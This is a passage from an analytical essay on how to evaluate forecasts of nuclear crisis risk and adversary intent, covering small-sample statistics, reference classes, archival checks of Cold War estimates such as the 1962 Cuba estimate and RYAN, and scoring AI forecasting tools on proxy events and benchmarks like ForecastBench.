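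Suppose a tool claims a 1% chance of nuclear use per crisis and the true chance is 2%. A test that wrongly rejects a correct claim no more than 5% of the time and catches this error 80% of the time would need roughly 800 crises, by the usual approximation. The claim predicts about eight nuclear uses in that many crises, but at the true rate there would be about 16 before the test was finished.

Counting years instead of crises does not help much in choosing between estimates of the risk. Martin Hellman, an engineer who contributed a chapter to Scouras's book, estimates the risk that nuclear deterrence fails at about 1% a year. At that risk, the chance of no failure in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025 would have been 45%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been 92%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, even though the chance of at least one failure in a century is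 63% at 1% a year and about 10% at 0.1%.

### Whether past crises are comparable

This arithmetic treats crises as independent trials, like throws of the same die, and they plainly aren't. Most of Kroenig's crises set the United States against the Soviet Union, and four set India against Pakistan. The same governments, and sometimes the same people, dealt with one crisis while remembering the last. They may have learned caution, or that they could push hard and get away with it. Either way, the outcomes are related, so the 20 crises carry less information than 20 independent trials would. If they are worth only ten independent trials, the upper limit goes back up to 26%.

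The chance of nuclear use also varies from crisis to crisis. Suppose 18 of the 20 crises each had a 0.1% chance of nuclear use and the other two each had a 20% chance. There would still have been a 63% chance of no nuclear use in any of them. A tool that gave 2% every time would be about right on average, but its estimate would be about 20 times too high for the 18 safer crises and ten times too low for the two dangerous ones. We could not detect these errors from the outcomes, because all 20 crises ended without nuclear use.

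Nuclear arsenals also change. *Threading the Needle* cites estimates that India and Pakistan each had eight warheads in 1999, when they fought over the Kargil heights in Kashmir. According to the National Academies, each is now thought to have more than 100. Because of such changes, Scouras, in *Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, distrusts any projection of nuclear risk over a decade or more. He especially doubts calculations, like the century-long one above, that compound an annual risk as though it would never fall.

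A's staff therefore have to choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases they consider similar enough to the strait to estimate a frequency from. They might use all 20 crises, which gives an upper limit of 14%. Or, because B has already sunk a frigate, they might keep only crises in which the two sides' forces fought each other. If four cases pass that test, the upper limit is 53%. Requiring a closer match leaves fewer cases and raises the limit, which would be 95% with a single case, even one that matched perfectly.

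Counting 1945 as well would give one use in 21 cases, raising the upper limit to 21% and the average under the uniform prior from 4.5% to 8.7%. A more consistent rule would include every war fought by a nuclear-armed state. That would add Vietnam, the Falklands and many others, so the estimate would fall again, but in most of those wars the opponent had no nuclear weapons.

Statistics can't settle which class is right, because the choice depends on a theory of what makes states use nuclear weapons. Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald argue in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) that different nuclear crises follow different logics. They think this explains why some studies find that nuclear weapons have no effect on how crises end, while others find limited or substantial effects. If they are right, a single rate for "nuclear crises" averages over crises that work differently. The National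 Academies likewise distinguish seven ways a nuclear war might start, including escalation, accident, unauthorised launch and false information. The absence of nuclear war in crises that risked deliberate escalation is weak evidence about the risk of accidental war.

### Near misses

With no cases of nuclear use to count, analysts can study the times it nearly happened. Engineers routinely do the same, since a plant that has never exploded may have had dozens of valve failures. The National Academies accept near misses and false alarms as partial evidence because some of the factors behind them are still present, but add that expert judgment has to fill the gaps.

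To estimate the risk of nuclear use from near misses, an analyst needs to know how often near misses occur and how often they end in nuclear use. History gives a rough figure for the first, but for the second, the record again contains only cases that did not end in use. Bennett's 13 accidental close calls, none of which led to a nuclear explosion, put an upper limit of 21% on the chance that the next one will. Multiplying the two estimates also compounds their errors.

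Near misses are also hard to interpret. If a duty officer stops a false alarm, the safeguards may have worked, or it may have been luck that this officer was on duty. Chatham House, in a study of such cases, leans towards luck. It argues that deterrence is not the only plausible explanation for the absence of nuclear war since 1945, and stresses the decisions of individuals, some of whom disobeyed their instructions. An optimist can take the same cases as evidence that people tend to refuse to escalate in a real crisis, so each additional near miss may well lower the optimist's estimate of the danger while raising the pessimist's.

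It is not always clear whether a crisis was a near miss. In February 2019 India bombed what it called a terrorist training camp at Balakot in Pakistan, and Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter. Lewis's *Night of Murder* cites reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, seriously considered a missile strike if Pakistan did not return the pilot, though the accounts vary. A Carnegie Endowment study (2026) of five India-Pakistan crises, including Balakot, finds no signals truly intended to show plans or preparations for nuclear use. Both may be right, since a conventional missile strike could have led to a nuclear escalation that neither government was preparing for. But anyone who builds a dataset has to record the crisis as either a near miss or not.

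Past near misses may also be a poor guide to the next one. In 1995 Russia briefly took a Norwegian weather-research rocket for a possible American attack. Scouras thinks many close calls were as unexpected and peculiar as this one, and that they should make us humble about prediction. He still thinks they are worth studying, because they show ways a nuclear war could start that nobody would otherwise have considered.

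### Histories without survivors

If an all-out nuclear war would have killed everyone who might later have studied the subject, historians could only ever find a past without such a war, whether its chance had been 1% or 30% per crisis. On this view, we can't infer anything about how likely the war was from the fact that it didn't happen.

A good objection to this is that someone who has survived 20 rounds of Russian roulette with a gun they never inspected has good reason to suspect the gun is empty, even though they could not have observed the opposite result. Similarly, at a 1% risk per crisis, about 82% of possible histories survive 20 crises, while at 30% fewer than one in a thousand do. Our survival would then be strong evidence against the higher figure. Philosophers still disagree about whether our survival is evidence or only a condition for having any evidence.

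For A's leader, the problem is smaller than it sounds, because the forecast concerns any nuclear use, and a single warhead fired at a warship would have left plenty of witnesses. The absence of limited nuclear use is therefore evidence on anyone's view. How much evidence is lost depends on how often limited use would have escalated. For illustration, if half of all nuclear uses would have led to a war that left nobody to keep records, someone who thinks that survival is not evidence should raise the upper limit based on 20 crises from 14% to about 24%.

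### Opposite conclusions from the same crises

Nuclear use may be too rare to study directly, and two articles in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization* suggest that it is also difficult to tell from the record who wins nuclear crises, even though each crisis has an outcome. Kroenig found that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal was more likely to win. He argues that its leaders expect to suffer less in a nuclear war, so they are willing to run a greater risk of one. Sechser and Fuhrmann, however, found that nuclear weapons gave states no advantage in forcing an adversary to give something up.

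Kroenig's question differs slightly from Sechser and Fuhrmann's, as he acknowledges in a later exchange with them. He compares the sizes of arsenals, while they compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't. He also defines winning more broadly. For example, he counts the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 as an American victory. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that China was at most deterred from attacking, and that nobody forced it to give anything up.

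Each side also thinks the other's evidence is bad. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, nuclear-armed states succeeded with 20% of their threats and other states with more than 30%. Kroenig points out that some of their results also favour states with weaker conventional forces. He finds this so implausible that he suspects a coding error. Selection could also explain it, because a weak state has good reason to make threats only when it expects to succeed. Sechser and Fuhrmann say their result survives a correction for this. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that the whole debate still neglects selection. They argue that when both sides had a chance to stay out, those that went ahead were well matched, and nobody could have predicted the winner beforehand. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), puts the success rate of nuclear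 threats at 30%.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's main reply to Kroenig is a count of his own 20 crises. Using the outcomes in the International Crisis Behavior data, they find that the side with the larger arsenal won only ten, which they compare to a coin flip. The comparison is misleading because nobody won eight of the other ten crises, and the side with the smaller arsenal was the sole winner only twice. If only the 12 decided crises are counted, their table supports Kroenig, because the side with the larger arsenal would have won ten or more only about 2% of the time if the two sides had been equally likely to win.

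Two defensible changes to the coding would move this finding above the usual 5% cut-off. The table lists both the United States and the Soviet Union as winners of the 1956 Suez crisis, so that crisis could count as a draw. It lists India as the winner of the 2001–02 stand-off, but *Threading the Needle* codes India's pressure on Pakistan as a failure. If neither crisis counts as a victory for the larger arsenal, the score is eight to two, and a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 5.5% of the time.

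Higgins and colleagues found the same fragility in Kroenig's full analysis. The article reports 52 observations, but these are 26 pairs of states, each entered once from either side. If one side wins, the other usually doesn't, so the second entry adds little. A faulty label in the data had also sorted the entries into 17 groups instead of 26, which made the result look more precise than it was. In the original analysis, a link at least this strong between arsenal size and victory would appear 0.3% of the time if there were no real link. Correcting the label raised that figure to 4%, and a better adjustment for small samples raised it to 7%. Higgins and colleagues made these corrections before changing any judgments about who had won or who had more warheads.

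Those judgments are also uncertain. Estimates of India's arsenal in the decade before the paper ranged from almost no warheads to 90, and estimates of Pakistan's from 24 to 90, so it is unclear which country was superior. Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent link between victory and having a force that can survive a first strike and retaliate. But they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases, and the warning presumably applies to this finding too.

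An AI tool that draws on this literature could advise A's leader that the larger arsenal usually prevails, or that arsenal size makes no difference, and cite a respectable article either way. An evaluator can test whether the advice depends on how crises such as Suez are coded by giving the tool the same crises under several defensible codings and checking whether its advice changes.

### Whether an overall estimate is worth having

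In 2023 the National Academies concluded that there is little direct evidence from which to estimate the probability of nuclear war. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki offer only limited information about conflicts with modern weapons. Analysts can also use models, similar events and expert opinion, but great uncertainty remains. The committee thought that a single figure for the overall risk might have "little or no policy relevance". It thought it more useful to ask narrower questions, such as whether a detector at a border crossing will pick up a given level of radiation, and to compare the risks of different options.

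Scouras also calls existing estimates of the overall risk, including those in the Lugar survey of experts, intuitive or simplistic. But he disagrees that a very uncertain answer is useless. If a careful analysis finds that the probability could be high or low, people who feel sure it is low have no good reason for their confidence. This is a fair point about long-term policy, where people are tempted to assume that a danger that has not materialised for 80 years has gone away.

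A frequency from past crises is less useful to A's leader because, whether it is 1% or 10%, it is the same for striking the airfield and for offering terms. To get separate frequencies, the staff would have to divide the 20 crises into those where a state struck and those where it held back, and each group would be smaller and less conclusive than the whole.

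## Check estimates of intent against what archives later revealed

A's leader would learn more from knowing why B moved its launchers than from any frequency. If B moved them out of fear, offering terms is probably safer than bombing the airfield. If B means to attack anyway, an offer may only give it time. Nobody in A can see B's reasons tonight, but in 30 years B's cabinet minutes may be open and its generals may have written memoirs. Someone could then use those records to check what A's staff wrote about B's reasons.

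Historians and intelligence services have checked some Cold War estimates against archives. They take a dated estimate, establish what evidence the analysts had on that date, and compare the analysts' account of the adversary with the adversary's own records. This tests the analysts' reading of motive as well as their prediction, because they can read a motive correctly and still predict the wrong action, as American analysts roughly did in September 1962.

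### The estimate of 19 September 1962

In the summer of 1962, Soviet ships were carrying large quantities of arms to Cuba, where Fidel Castro had set up a communist government. In Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), the American intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Castro from an American attempt to overthrow him. They saw that the Soviet Union could gain a considerable military advantage from basing medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba, but thought this incompatible with Soviet practice and riskier than anything Moscow had yet tried against the United States. They believed Soviet leaders knew that an offensive base might provoke the invasion Moscow wanted to prevent. They considered a submarine base more likely than missiles.

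On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimate, admitted that it "came down on the wrong side". He tried to explain why in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964), a secret article for the CIA's journal.

The estimate was wrong about the missiles but largely right about the motive. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith 2007), a later article in the same journal, draws on historical research published after the Cold War. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was very worried about losing Cuba to an American invasion, and the missiles' wider strategic value seems to have mattered less to him. He calculated that once the missiles were operational, they would stop the United States from acting even after it discovered them, whereas the Americans expected missiles to provoke an invasion.

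In 1964, after the crisis was over, Kent guessed that Moscow had seen weakness in the American response to setbacks in Cuba, Berlin and Laos. According to Smith, Khrushchev in fact saw the United States as aggressive. Kent was one of the most experienced analysts in Washington, and he probably misjudged the Soviet motive even though he knew what the Soviet Union had done.

### Whether a wrong answer means a bad estimate

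Part of Kent's defence is that the analysts lacked the evidence. The agencies collected more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba in the six months before the photographs. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight that might have referred to the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of these should have made the analysts pause, but none had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly shown that ground observers were mistaken. This defence is fair, because the analysts could not have used reports they did not have.

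Kent also appeals to precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier Cold War crises, so he and his colleagues expected caution again. Those crises were few, and a pattern found in a few cases can easily fail to hold.

The weakest part of the defence is Kent's claim that the estimators missed the decision because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". Any forecaster could use this excuse, because any surprising action can be called a mistake afterwards. It is also debatable whether this one was a mistake. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Castro stayed in power until 2008. If Khrushchev's main aim was to protect Castro, as the estimate said, the gamble was not a complete failure.

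Smith mainly criticizes the analysts for taking for granted that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro. Nothing in Kent's article suggests anyone examined this assumption. The criticism would have been just as valid if Khrushchev had sent no missiles, so it is more useful than the outcome for judging the analysts' work.

The outcome is still some evidence of whose judgment was better. CIA director John McCone had told senior officials on 10 August that he expected the Soviets to take the risk. Neither McCone nor the analysts gave a number, but suppose he meant 60% and they meant 10%. The arrival of the missiles then favours McCone by six to one. However, someone who always expected the worst would have been right too. Kent warns that people who make worst-case estimates are never taken by surprise, but soon find that nobody listens. To tell whether McCone had insight or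 was just a pessimist, we would need a record of his other predictions.

The estimate was also worded so that it could hardly have turned out wrong. A CIA cable of 18 September, catalogued as *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, summarised the judgment that missiles were unlikely "unless there is a radical change in Soviet policy", and sending missiles was itself a radical change in policy.

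Archives can also show whether analysts changed their minds at the right speed. Kent's board reissued an estimate only when firm new evidence pointed to a significant departure from it. Kent thought the reports that arrived before 14 October justified, at most, softening the original "highly unlikely" and adding a note about a possible threat. That might have meant raising the estimated probability from 5% to 15%. Under its rule, the board had no way to record such a change, even though the probability had tripled.

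### The KGB's search for a first strike

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and the East German security ministry, the Stasi, took part. The United States was not planning such an attack, so RYAN is a rare case in which the adversary's intent is fairly clear.

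RYAN was built around a computer model. The fullest account of the model is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advised the White House. The KGB began developing the model in the mid-1970s and first ran it in 1979. It held about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly chosen because Soviet experts thought such factors had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 staff updated it, and the state planning committee supplied classified figures on the Soviet budget, labour force and currency reserves. The Politburo, the top leadership of the Communist Party, received monthly reports.

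The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 percent and would have a comfortable margin at 70. If the figure fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 it had fallen to 45. According to one account, whose source is redacted, the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of the figure falling below 40. But the Board found no link between the model and military plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had made its own plans based on the figures.

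All of this measured relative power. The KGB turned it into an estimate of intent by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively superior. The designers could have checked that assumption against the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and it did not attack the Soviet Union. Adding more data on relative power could not correct the estimate, because the error was in the assumption.

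Officers abroad looked for more direct signs. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated Stasi files, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer count 292 indicators, including activity in the White House parking lot. The Stasi's own catalogue, *Indicators to recognize adversarial preparations for a surprise nuclear missile attack* (Wilson Center, 1984), groups them under politics and the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy.

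A list this long produces alarms even when nobody is planning anything. If each of the 292 signs appears by chance in 5% of ordinary months, headquarters should expect to see about 15 of them every month. Someone who didn't know this was normal would find 15 signs of war frightening. To interpret the signs, the KGB would have had to count how many appeared in quiet times and record missing signs as carefully as present ones.

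The orders also encouraged officers to report what Moscow feared. According to a memorandum reprinted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021), Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that his station did not believe in the threat and ignored the orders until it saw that Moscow was serious. In summer 1983 it sent some reports that he later thought might have added to Moscow's alarm. Headquarters had asked for signs of an attack and counted such reports as evidence, even though the officers who sent them were sceptical. American agencies may have added to this evidence. The FBI told the Board that some material passed to Moscow through double agents could have suggested that the United States was able and willing to strike first.

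Some of the people running RYAN saw the danger. The Stasi (1984) recorded talks that August in which KGB experts described a new system based on "objective" indicators, meant to be hard to manipulate. According to Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, the same group of documents contains hints that officials on both sides worried about a lack of "clear-headedness". But a sign that an enemy cannot fake may still be ambiguous, as the movement of B's launchers is.

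### How alarmed Moscow was in 1983

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year it used new message formats and simulated a move from normal readiness through several stages of alert. The Soviet air force responded by putting fighter-bomber units in East Germany on heightened alert, with some aircraft armed and ready to fly within 30 minutes. American intelligence reported in December that a Soviet air army in Poland had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

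Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw part of this at the time and advised against putting American aircraft on alert. He later wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised had he known the rest. Gordievsky reported that analysts in Moscow expected a real attack to begin from the alert stage that NATO was simulating that week. They could therefore have taken an American alert as confirmation that an attack was coming.

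In May and August 1984, the American agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They attributed the Soviet talk of war to propaganda and pointed out that only selected air units had gone on alert. They argued that Moscow would have prepared all its forces if it had expected an attack.

The Board disagreed strongly in 1990, after reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews. It thought the fear was probably real, at least among some leaders, and that the estimates given to the president had understated the risk. Its criticism of the method is more convincing than its own conclusion about Soviet beliefs. The analysts had not said beforehand what a frightened but cautious Soviet Union would do. Some intelligence officials later told the Board that they would expect a limited alert from a government that wanted to be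 ready without making matters worse, so the alert could not show which explanation was right. The analysts also wrote as though they were sure, even though they admitted knowing little about how the Kremlin made decisions.

The Board wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation, estimate how likely it was, and describe what would happen if the government wrongly rejected it. Even if analysts had put only a 20% chance on the fear being real, a president could reasonably have acted as if it were. Ignoring a real fear could have led to war, while respecting an imaginary one might have meant changing an exercise. Kent had dismissed lists of possibilities as useless to a planner, but he was thinking of lists without probabilities.

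Later accounts still disagree. The CIA (1997), in a study of the war scare, judged that genuine fear was closer to the truth than disinformation. The National Security Archive, which fought for 12 years to have the Board's report released, calls that report the strongest evidence that the danger was real. The historian Simon Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), arguing from the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries that RYAN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that the Pact's observers watched the exercise calmly. Documents in Unredacted lend his argument some support, since they show that the KGB created a new division for RYAN only in July 1984. The State Department's historians thought it "unclear" whether Soviet leaders believed an attack was coming.

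Both sides could be partly right. The air force alert is well documented and shows that somebody in the Soviet command took the exercise seriously, even though observers in allied capitals were calm. But an air marshal can order precautions against an attack he thinks very unlikely, and no public document shows that the top leaders expected a strike that week. Gordievsky, the most famous witness, knew nothing of the alert and suspected that the war scare might be a ploy in Soviet domestic politics. The 1984 estimates may therefore have been right about the leaders, but even then they would have been overconfident, given what the analysts knew.

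### What leaders and intelligence services look at

People in these disputes often disagreed about which evidence mattered. In 1984, CIA director William Casey sent President Ronald Reagan a memorandum challenging the May estimate. He pointed to measures that were expensive for Moscow, such as keeping soldiers in service longer and no longer using the army to help with the harvest. Casey argued that a government that only wanted to frighten foreigners could have done so more cheaply.

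Many theorists of international relations would expect observers to judge an adversary's intentions by its costly actions, because these are harder to fake than words. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo tested that expectation in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014). She compared what leaders and intelligence services wrote privately about an adversary's intentions in three cases: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the United States facing the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency, and the United States facing the Soviet Union during Ronald Reagan's second term.

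She found that leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions and on information that fitted what they already believed. Intelligence services mostly inferred intentions from military capabilities, which they had the staff and expertise to track. Neither group consistently gave costly actions the weight that theory suggests. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev after meeting him, while the agencies kept pointing to the Soviet arsenal. Neville Chamberlain met Adolf Hitler in September 1938 and came away thinking he could rely on Hitler's word. Personal impressions helped Reagan and badly misled Chamberlain, so we can't tell from her finding whom to believe.

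The KGB's model is an extreme example of inferring intentions from capabilities, though Yarhi-Milo studied only Western governments. The Cuba estimate fits the pattern she found less well, because Kent's colleagues gave most weight to past Soviet behaviour. A pattern based on three cases may have many exceptions.

If A's leader has met B's president and thinks he is frightened, but the tool rates him as aggressive, the staff should find out what that rating is based on. A tool that mostly counts launchers will tend to reach the same estimate as analysts who also count launchers. The match adds little because both estimates use the same evidence.

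### What the archives leave out

Failures attract more study than successes. The introduction to the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* ranks the Cuba estimate among the greatest blunders in the history of American intelligence estimates. But Kent's office produced 50 to 80 estimates a year, and he claimed that hundreds had correctly predicted what foreign governments would do. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the famous mistakes alone. A fairer test would score a random sample of old estimates, but this would be slow, and the adversary's files are still closed for many of them.

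Deception makes estimates difficult to judge even when the answer is known. In 1962 the Soviet Union named its operation Anadyr, after a town in Siberia, and hid the destination from its own troops. It issued winter clothing to some of the units bound for the Caribbean, according to Heitchue (2022). An analyst who saw the clothing and predicted an Arctic exercise would have been wrong despite reasoning sensibly from planted evidence. A forecaster with a good record against open adversaries may therefore do badly against one that plants evidence.

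Sometimes there is no intention to discover because the adversary has not yet decided. Kent separated facts that are hidden from matters that nobody has decided, and compared estimating the second kind to asking people in 1964 about their holiday plans for 1965. Cuba was a case of hidden facts. Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, a review written a month after the crisis began, concluded that Moscow must have decided by the spring to build up Cuba as a military base. Yet the September estimate treated the choice of more offensive weapons as still open. But if B's president is undecided when the estimate is made, the best possible estimate is a probability. His archive will record what he chose later, so a sensible estimate of 50% will look like hesitation to anyone who checks it against that record.

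Governments also choose what to release. In 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages on Able Archer, including Perroots's memorandum, from an official history it had published in 2021. The National Security Archive (2025) has republished the pages. The most important Soviet files remain secret, and most of the Stasi files that Schaefer and colleagues present are not about Able Archer. Historians therefore have to infer what a few officials in Moscow believed from the records of Soviet allies and enemies.

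Witnesses can't always fill gaps in the archives. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, recalled in 1988 that the president thought the Soviets were either faking their fear or paranoid in a way that shouldn't bother Washington. But Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November 1983 that they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. Recollections of a Soviet leader's private fears deserve at least as much caution as McFarlane's account of Reagan's opinion.

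Archives also open too late to help whoever needs the forecast. The Board's report became public in 2015, 32 years after the exercise, and Russia may never release the files that might show whether the Kherson estimate was right. If B keeps its papers closed for 32 years, A's staff will have stopped using their tool decades before they can check whether it estimated the intentions of B's president correctly.

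## Test the forecaster on events that do resolve

A's staff will get an answer much sooner if they score the tool on events that happen often and are over within weeks. These *proxy events*, such as mobilisations or limited strikes, stand in for nuclear use. The staff ask the tool about hundreds of them, wait for the outcomes and compute a Brier score. Then they argue that a tool which forecasts strikes well will also forecast nuclear use well. The scoring is routine, and AI systems now score very well, but the argument is much less secure. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists slow feedback and "elusive proxies" among the features of extreme risks that make ordinary forecasting tournaments a poor fit for them.

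### Where AI forecasting stands

The best-known record comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each round has 500 questions. Software generates half of them, called "dataset questions", from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The institute takes the other half, called "market questions", from four platforms where people bet on events or post predictions. Entrants may use web search, extra training and several models at once. The human benchmark is 39 *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, who answered one set of questions in July 2024.

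AI caught up with human superforecasters faster than many people expected. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, recall that the statistician Nate Silver predicted this would take 10 to 15 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, written when superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points, extrapolated that AI would match them in November 2026.

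The institute announced probable parity four months before that date, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The p-value for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the test does not show a difference in accuracy between these systems and the superforecasters. Too little data can also produce this result, and the institute warns that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially.

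The comparison is also indirect, because the newest systems and the superforecasters have no questions in common. On market questions, the institute corrects for difficulty by subtracting the market's squared error from the forecaster's. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on questions where the market scored 0.100, a lead of 0.017. Cassi's lead, on different questions, is 0.022. The institute acknowledges that extrapolating from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

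*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, gives a more direct comparison. The forecasting platform Metaculus puts the same questions to AI bots and to ten of its best human forecasters, called Pros, and hides the Pros' answers so that the bots can't copy them. In the summer tournament, the Pros scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

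*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and the Metaculus results broadly support this. Typical Metaculus questions are about next quarter's car sales or a company's stock-market filing. A's staff can reasonably expect a good tool to match a superforecaster on those, but their own questions are about a frigate, a strait and an airfield.

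### What the scores reward

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in this dispute. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, it argues that only some of ForecastBench's questions resemble those its clients ask, which are mostly about new situations with little data. Its July reply to the parity claim, *Not So Fast*, cites two of the institute's own examples of market questions: whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Both are clearly far from a nuclear crisis, regardless of Good Judgment's commercial interest.

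The company also objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, and that the institute is comparing improving machines with old human forecasts. That last objection was fair in July, but the Metaculus tournaments use current human forecasters and have produced much the same result.

A different objection matters more for A's leader. ForecastBench gives entrants a market price from ten days before a market-question forecast is due, and an entrant can do well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, found that 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after correction for running 527 tests. Cassi and the superforecasters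 came closest.

This comparison is slightly harsh because it uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the one entrants received. But three-quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better than they would have by copying the older price.

The institute runs its own basic models with and without the market price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 points. With the price, the models score 68.1, less than the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it. Without it, they score 51.5. These models lack the leading entrants' search tools, so A's tool may do much better without prices. A market on whether B will shell a port by Friday may not exist, or may have only a dozen traders. The staff should therefore test the tool with market prices removed from its instructions and its search results.

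The best systems seem to add information that the market price lacks. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested a system from the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but an average of the two beat the market alone, which could not happen if the system had merely copied the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for general-purpose models across 25 ForecastBench rounds, with no improvement as models grew. The difference may come from Bridgewater's elaborate search procedure. If so, the staff need to test the whole system they intend to use, because they would learn little from testing only the model inside it.

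### Questions closer to the crisis

A test for A's tool should use the lower thresholds of real crises, such as alerts, mobilisations, limited strikes and ceasefires. Human forecasters have already tried to predict some of these. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India promised to respond. The Swift Centre, a non-profit with a panel of experienced forecasters, published its predictions in UnHerd (2025) on 5 May, two days before the fighting began. It first asked the panel whether a clash would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties before 15 May. The average answer was 8.5%, with individual answers from 2% to 28%. The other forecasts depended on that one.

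| Event | If 100 or more casualties | If fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 deaths among the two countries' forces before 30 June | 19% | 2.3% |
| Either country uses a nuclear weapon | 3.3% | 0.1% |

The panel's starting probabilities depended heavily on the reference class. Some forecasters counted two clashes of this size in 35 years, or about 0.2% per fortnight. Another counted six smaller conflicts since 1971, one of which had grown large enough, and started from about 15%. The second approach suits a crisis that has already begun, but it is based on only one event.

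The fighting lasted four days. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) reports that about 70 soldiers and civilians died before a ceasefire on 10 May, and that each side fired missiles deep into the other's territory for the first time since both acquired nuclear weapons. If "casualties" means deaths, as the forecasters seem to have assumed, the total stayed below 100 and the 8.5% forecast gets a very good Brier score of 0.007. But soldiers normally count the wounded as casualties too. If including them took the total past 100, the score would be 0.84, which is very poor. The nuclear question, as printed, has no end date.

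The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform, was more careful when it asked about renewed fighting that summer. It required at least 100 uniformed casualties, including at least one death, excluded accidents, and specified how to treat a battle that ran past the 30 September deadline. The answer was no, and the crowd's final forecast was 0%. That forecast shows little skill, because the crowd could make it when almost no time was left for a battle. An evaluator has to decide in advance which date's forecast to score.

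Good Judgment Open, the company's public site, asked forecasters when Pakistan would strike Indian territory outside Kashmir. The strike came before 14 May, the period to which the crowd gave its highest probability, 34%. It gave 32% to no strike before 19 July. Only 24 people took part, compared with an average of 154 for older questions, because the crisis ended before more could join.

Speed is one reason to want an AI tool for this work. According to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap*, James Newport of the Swift Centre said that its panel produced forecasts for the India–Pakistan and Israel–Iran conflicts within 12 hours. The recap includes no scores for either set of forecasts. Newport recommends breaking a nuclear scenario into precursor events, partly so that officials know what to watch. UnHerd reported that, during the 2026 war with Iran, the centre's forecasters gave a 30%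 chance that the United States would send more than 1,000 troops into Iran before 31 May, a question that a judge could settle with little argument.

A's staff could turn this practice into a proper test. They would write a standard list of questions now and have the tool answer them within hours of the start of any crisis between two armed rivals. They would lock the answers and let outsiders judge the outcomes. The International Crisis Behavior data record about five crises a year on average, so the test would cover a few dozen crises in several years. Answers about the same crisis would be correlated, but the test would still produce more evidence than anyone can gather about nuclear use.

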